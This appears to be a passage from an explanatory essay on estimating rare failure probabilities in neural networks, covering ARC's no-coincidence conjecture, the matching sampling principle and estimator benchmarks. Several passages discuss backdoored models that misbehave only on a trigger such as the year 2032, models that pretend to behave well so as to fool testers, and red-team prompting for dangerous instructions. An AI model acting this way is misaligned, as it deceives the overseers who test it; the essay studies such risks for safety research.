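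Like the 0.841 at the start, this is a probability over an ensemble. Any particular circuit either is avoiding or isn't. Some simple circuits are avoiding, such as the one that flips every bit, which turns final zeros into final ones. A random draw occasionally produces such a circuit, so for large n the probability that a random circuit is avoiding is far greater than e^(−2ⁿ). The perfect scrambler is only a model of a random circuit, as Cramér's random set was of the primes.

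The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, and accepts or rejects the explanation in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The program would accept at least one reasonably short explanation for every avoiding circuit, but for 99% of random circuits it would accept no explanation at all.

The 99% allows the checker to wrongly accept some circuits that aren't avoiding. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. We would then expect only one case where final zeros lead to final zeros, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of being avoiding. No other structure distinguishes the avoiding circuits of this type from the rest, so a checker that accepts "it leaves the first n bits alone" as an explanation for the avoiding ones will accept it for the others too. If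 the checker could never accept a circuit that isn't avoiding, the explanations would amount to proofs. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt because it implies that whenever a logic puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

An earlier version of the conjecture was about explaining why a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. ARC dropped it for two reasons. Many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output on every input, so always outputting 1 would be no coincidence. A checker could also ignore the explanation, run the circuit on a few random inputs, and accept if every output was 1. Random testing doesn't help with avoiding circuits when n is large, because a circuit that isn't avoiding may have too few inputs that reveal this for sampling to find one.

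If the conjecture is true, every circuit that beats such extreme odds has something about it that an estimator could in principle use. ARC says a refutation might make it lose confidence that trained networks are explainable in this sense. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a proof or a refutation. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* offers a proof that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, but this doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit is avoiding by sheer luck.

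### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for random networks that could replace the reversible circuits. For this they need an ensemble in which the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, and whether they are depends on the function σ that each neuron applies. In very wide and deep networks with suitably scaled weights, the correlation between the outputs for two different inputs shrinks towards 0 exactly when σ is nonlinear and its average over a standard bell curve is 0. (The result excludes pairs where one input is a multiple of the other.)

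ReLU fails this condition because it never gives a negative result, and its average is 0.399. This average is the same for all inputs, so it makes the signals from different inputs more alike at every layer. Even two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and repeating the calculation twice gives the 0.60 used earlier. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU's output removes the effect. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the limiting correlations in very wide networks are:

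| Layers passed | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.399 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

With more layers, the middle column approaches 1, so a very deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output for every input of a given size. The right-hand column approaches 0. Tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, also meets the condition because its positive and negative values cancel.

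This independence is weaker than that of random reversible circuits, where the remaining dependence is exponentially small. A network of finite width has further effects of order 1/n, and for most choices of σ the width has to grow exponentially with the depth to keep them small. In networks of practical size, the remaining dependence shrinks only like a power of 1/n.

Dunbar and Aaronson's own conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The supposedly rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. The checker must again accept some explanation for every network with the property, and no explanation for 99% of random networks. They say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

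As worded, however, the conjecture has a problem. Each output number is negative with probability 1/2, so a given input produces an all-negative output with probability 1/2ⁿ. With 2ⁿ inputs, there is on average one such output. If the outputs behave as though they were independent, the probability that there are none is about 1/e, or 37%, so the property isn't rare. (The probability is still about 37% after accounting for the fact that opposite inputs to a tanh network give opposite outputs.) The checker would then have to accept explanations for about 37% of random networks while accepting none for 99% of them, which is impossible.

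One way to repair the conjecture is to require only the first half of the output numbers to be negative. The expected number of inputs that meet this condition is 2^(n/2), and the probability that no input meets it falls to about e^(−2^(n/2)), which is tiny even for n = 20. No one seems to have published a proof or refutation of a network version with a property this rare either.

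## One trained network that rarely fails: choosing what the probability ranges over

People mostly want probabilities for trained, released networks rather than random ones. Suppose a company says that its chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million. The chatbot writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random number generator picks one according to those probabilities. The answer is therefore a deterministic function f(w, x, s) of the weights w, the prompt x and the generator's seed s. The company hasn't said which of these three inputs vary.

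### Four readings of one in a million

The company probably means an average over inputs, with fixed weights and prompts drawn from some stated distribution, such as last month's requests. But it could also mean an average over seeds for a single prompt, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the prompt's elicitation probability. On a third reading, the probability ranges over all the models that the same training could have produced. On a fourth, it is the credence of an analyst who doesn't know everything about these weights.

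The readings give different probabilities in the following invented case. One prompt in 10,000 is risky. On risky prompts the released model gives a harmful answer for 1% of seeds, and on other prompts it never does. One in 50 runs of the company's training procedure produces a model with this flaw, and the rest produce harmless models. An analyst knows all this except whether the released model has the flaw. She has tried it on a million random prompts and seen no harmful answers.

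| What varies | What stays fixed | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and seeds | The released weights | 1 in 1 million |
| Seeds | The released weights and a risky prompt | 1 in 100 |
| Seeds | The released weights and an ordinary prompt | 0 |
| Training runs, prompts and seeds | The training procedure | 1 in 50 million |
| Whatever the analyst can't rule out | Her test results | 1 in 134 million |
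| Nothing | Weights, prompt and seed | 0 or 1 |

The analyst starts with a credence of 0.02 that the model has the flaw. A flawed model would pass a million tests with probability 0.37, so after the tests her credence falls to about 0.0075. Multiplying this by one in a million gives her figure in the table.

All these figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. Over a billion requests, the released model will give about 1,000 harmful answers. The analyst's credence is 99.3% that there will be none and 0.7% that there will be about 1,000. Her expected number is therefore about 7, although she thinks anything close to 7 is very unlikely. As with the reactors, the first figure depends on the stated distribution. If risky prompts rise to one in 100, it becomes one in 10,000.

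### Training the same model again

Finding the figure for training runs requires repeating the training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen further trained 100 copies of one language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on test sentences similar to the training ones. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

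That study repeated only the last stage of training, which takes the least computation. For *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues repeated all of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most runs developed in much the same way, with a few outliers.

Neither study measured one-in-a-million failures, but the swapped sentences show that copies that agree closely on ordinary inputs can disagree completely on unusual ones, which is where rare failures occur. Ten runs can also easily miss a flaw like the one in the table. If one run in 50 has it, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten will.

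### Why random weights are a poor comparison

Training starts with a draw from the random-weight ensemble and then changes the weights many thousands of times, each time because the change is likely to improve the outputs. The trained network's weights are therefore not a random draw from that ensemble, although it would be a much easier reference class to sample, since drawing random weights takes almost no compute.

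In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) tried to measure how far training takes a network from a typical random one. They used Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, and estimated the probability that a random draw of starting weights would land in the region around its trained weights where the network's predictions stay almost the same. Their estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

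To get this number, they moved away from the trained weights in a random direction until the predictions had changed by more than a set amount, and recorded the distance. Repeating this for many directions gives an estimate of the region's size. The region extends much further in a few rare directions, which contribute nearly all of its volume. Random sampling almost always misses these directions, so the simple method gives probabilities that are millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by favouring directions in which the network is less sensitive, using records that common training software already keeps. They say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are.

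A tiny probability doesn't by itself show that a network is special. Any exact order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷. The way the estimated probability changed during Pythia's training is better evidence. It fell steeply early on and then kept falling, as we would expect if training moves the weights into regions that random draws hardly ever reach.

A guarantee that averages over random weights, such as the one for cumulant propagation, is therefore almost no help with a network as rare as this.

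Pollock's rule of direct inference suggests a narrower class, the random networks that fit the training data as well as this one does. That would be a good reference class if the probability of training producing a behaviour were proportional to the share of these networks that have it. Scherlis and Belrose discuss several versions of this idea, which they call the volume hypothesis. They think the strictest version is probably false for real networks but find looser ones reasonable.

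One of their experiments compared an image classifier trained normally with one also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data well, but the second ended up in a smaller region, and the researchers could detect this without using the separate images. If the chance of training ending in a region is roughly proportional to the region's size, networks that generalise this badly should be rarer than ordinary ones.

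Even then, people may select again after training. A company that trains ten models and releases the one with the best safety scores has changed the reference class, particularly if some of the models scored well by luck.

### A hundred inputs that all give 1

An analyst with only one network can still average over its inputs. Suppose the network outputs 0 or 1 for each string of n bits, and a rough calculation from its weights suggests that the average output is 0. The analyst tries 100 random strings and gets 1 every time, so sampling gives an estimate of 1. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes another kind of estimator, which adds up the observed values and keeps the original guess of 0 for all the other strings, as in Winer's treatment of the Liouville function. It would return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20.

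The case for sampling is very strong because its guarantee holds for each network individually. If the average were 0.0001, the chance of getting 100 ones from 100 samples would be about 1 in 10⁴⁰². Anyone betting on the next random string should bet on 1.

The argument for 100/2ⁿ assumes that we want to know why the outputs are 1. Sampling shows there must be a reason but doesn't reveal it. If the network outputs 1 for every string, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and an estimator given this explanation would also return 1. Until the estimator has it, the low estimate is a sign that something important remains unexplained.

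This can matter for safety, since a sample is only representative of the source it came from. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The model would pass any number of tests on prompts from 2026. Someone who knew why it passed them would also know that the reason depends on the date.

ARC allows an estimator to choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the remaining ones are similar. The 1 is best understood as an estimate of the share of strings that give a 1, and the 100/2ⁿ as a measure of how much of that share the analyst has accounted for.

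### The matching sampling principle

An estimator that refuses to generalise from a sample seems bound to do worse than sampling. ARC conjectures that, with the right explanation, it never has to. A first version of this matching sampling principle says that every network architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights w has an explanation Π, at most about as long as w itself, that satisfy three conditions for any tolerance ε:

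1. Apart from a constant factor, G takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. The squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs.
3. G is mechanistic, which roughly means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

This version has a loophole, because Π could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, the context. Π has to work for a random c, and there can be far too many contexts for Π to list the answers. The second condition becomes

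average over c of (G(w, Π, c, ε) − average over x of f(w, c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of (variance over x of f(w, c, x))

ARC supports the principle with an example. A circuit has 100 input bits, and a simple calculation suggests that it outputs 1 on half of all strings, but the true share is 49%. About 10,000 random samples are enough to notice the difference. ARC argues that such a difference must have a cause, which Π can identify. Different parts of the circuit might use the same inputs, or only the first ten bits might affect the output, with 502 of their 1,024 combinations giving 1. In the second case, Π lists the bits that matter and G tries all 1,024 combinations. If G has time for only 512, it counts the 1s among those and estimates that half of the rest also give 1. Its typical error is 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples.

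The advantage here is modest because the 1,024 outputs follow no pattern. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure. In its simple example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸.

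The principle is that a good explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. ARC's second version, "train and explain", addresses this. Let T be a training procedure that turns a random seed into weights. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining procedure that receives the same seed, runs for at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and produces a good enough Π. The error bound now averages over training seeds as well as contexts. Its reference class is therefore the set of models that the same training could have produced, which avoids the main problem with random weights. The estimator could still be badly wrong about a rare training run.

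ARC also has a cryptographic reason for watching the training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code beyond what its outputs show. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, studying the finished network might be hopeless, but an observer who recorded each piece of structure as it formed would not have to unscramble anything.

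The largest gap in the principle is the word "mechanistic", which ARC says it cannot yet define formally. One rule of thumb, which ARC calls not entirely correct, is that a mechanistic estimator avoids random sampling. The later rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour, either for the whole network or for any object built from it. Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle. Dropping the mechanistic condition would not help, because ordinary sampling already meets the other two conditions on average.

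There is also no general way to write down an explanation. In 2026 ARC acknowledged that it did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying structure and passing it to an estimator. Its best results concern random networks. For trained weights, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with a single very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights.

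### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on three small trained language models, with one, two and four layers. These models always output the token with the highest score, so the probability ranges only over prompts, not over sampling seeds.

The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token when given random prompts. The prompts came from eight distributions, each of which drew tokens independently. One produced random hexadecimal strings, another produced pieces of Python code ending in a colon, and a third produced "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton selected 256 tokens whose probabilities, measured over about 4.3 billion runs, were between 1 in a billion and 1 in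 100,000. The estimators could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually miss these tokens.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts that favour the rare output and then corrects for the bias. Suppose an output requires three particular words in the prompt, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so its overall probability is one in a billion. A tester who drew each of these words half of the time would see the output on one run in eight. Each such run is weighted by (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 in a billion, so the average is still one in a billion. Wu and Hilton's first version adjusts each position in the prompt separately. Their second changes one token at a time in a random walk towards prompts with a higher score for the target, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together.

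The other two methods extrapolate from numbers inside the network. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the network's final activations on each run into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the two parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

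Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell curve, which was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, the separate adjustments worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. This was disappointing for ARC's programme, because QLD was the method closest to its ideas. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find prompts that trigger the output. If a model computed SHA-256, nobody could find a prompt that produced a chosen output, although estimating that output's probability would be easy.

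The ranking also depends on how the errors are scored. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton's score is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of 0 has no finite score. Because many methods often returned 0, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that nobody would know the true probabilities in a real application. They repeated the tests without this adjustment, using a score that stays finite when the estimate is 0, and found that importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens. They also introduced a method that approaches the rare token in stages. It starts with a set of possible activations, keeps those that come closest to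 producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Nine stages that each keep one in ten would give an estimate of one in a billion.

With a score that treats high and low errors about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the score penalized low estimates much more than high ones, because QLD's estimates tend to be too high. A safety inspector might therefore prefer QLD, while someone who has to pay for false alarms might prefer the new method.

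Both methods change what the probability ranges over, because they work with artificial activations, some of which may not correspond to any prompt. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. In 4.3 billion runs, a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times, so the typical error is nearly 50%.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A chatbot writes whole answers instead of single tokens, and its answer to a given prompt can change with the random seed. Jones and colleagues therefore separate variation across seeds from variation across prompts. For each prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the probability over seeds that the prompt produces the behavior being studied. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

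They found that this growth is often regular enough to extrapolate. The logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and halving it again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer whose tests never produced a harmful answer could still forecast that one was likely after release.

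In one set of tests, researchers prompted Claude models for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the prompts. The forecasts use only the ten highest values, so a few unusual prompts can change them considerably.

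This approach assumes that unseen prompts continue the trend of the observed ones, an assumption a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to make. The assumption is reasonable if both sets of prompts come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume. The approach would not detect the model that starts failing in 2032, because prompts from earlier years would show no trend towards failure.

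For a single prompt, the elicitation probability may be too small to measure by repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, and weight those answers by how likely the original model was to write them. In some versions the altered model writes only the first few tokens and the original finishes the answer, which keeps the distribution of sampled answers closer to the original model's and makes the estimate more stable.

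### Disagreements about ARC's programme

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical about its plans. His main worry, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people did so in the text it learned from, and an estimator has to accept this as a fact. But an estimator that can accept such facts might also accept "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to". The estimator would then be no better than sampling at detecting a model that is only pretending to behave well. Matolcsi also doubts that an explaining procedure with limited time could tell which facts are worth explaining.

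In a 2026 comment on the essay, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that ARC's position had become clearer and bolder. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, including how much losing the queen reduces a chess-playing model's chance of winning. Only facts about the outside data may go unexplained, and they should be as simple as possible. The fact about "Obama" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher also thinks that the procedure for finding explanations no longer has to include a way of selecting what to explain, because estimators can compute unimportant details when given more time.

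The reply makes the programme easier to test, since ARC could no longer excuse a failure on a chess-playing network by appealing to facts about the world, but the difficulty remains for chatbots. Another commenter from ARC had earlier agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid the question, because potentially dangerous models learn from real data.

Real data also affect the probabilities directly. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a catastrophe that requires 20 features of the network to be active at once. If each is active on one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if people's requests always activate them together, the probability is 1 in 100. We might not be able to tell which is the case from the network's weights. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs by sampling, on the grounds that training may have shaped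 a model to fool its testers, but nothing has shaped nature to do so. However, we might learn nothing about such a rare combination from a sample of ordinary size.

Some triggers are hard to include in any useful distribution. A model might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers can't write such a prompt, and a random guess would be right with a probability so small that an estimator's other errors could easily exceed it. ARC says its methods would need to handle distributions that nobody can efficiently sample from.

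ARC also points out that an inaccurate estimate could still be useful. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would practically never take one by accident. A model that was only pretending to be harmless would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. Even if this happened only once in a trillion tests, it would take catastrophic actions far more often than the harmless model, and a rough estimate might be enough to tell them apart.

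When an estimate is very small, though, the risk that the argument behind it is wrong can be larger than the estimate itself, as the risk of a shared mistake was for the two shutdown systems. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same point about scientific calculations of catastrophic risks. If an analyst thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the three conditions in ARC's earlier example always occur together, her credence that the next input will cause a catastrophe should be about 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻¹⁸.
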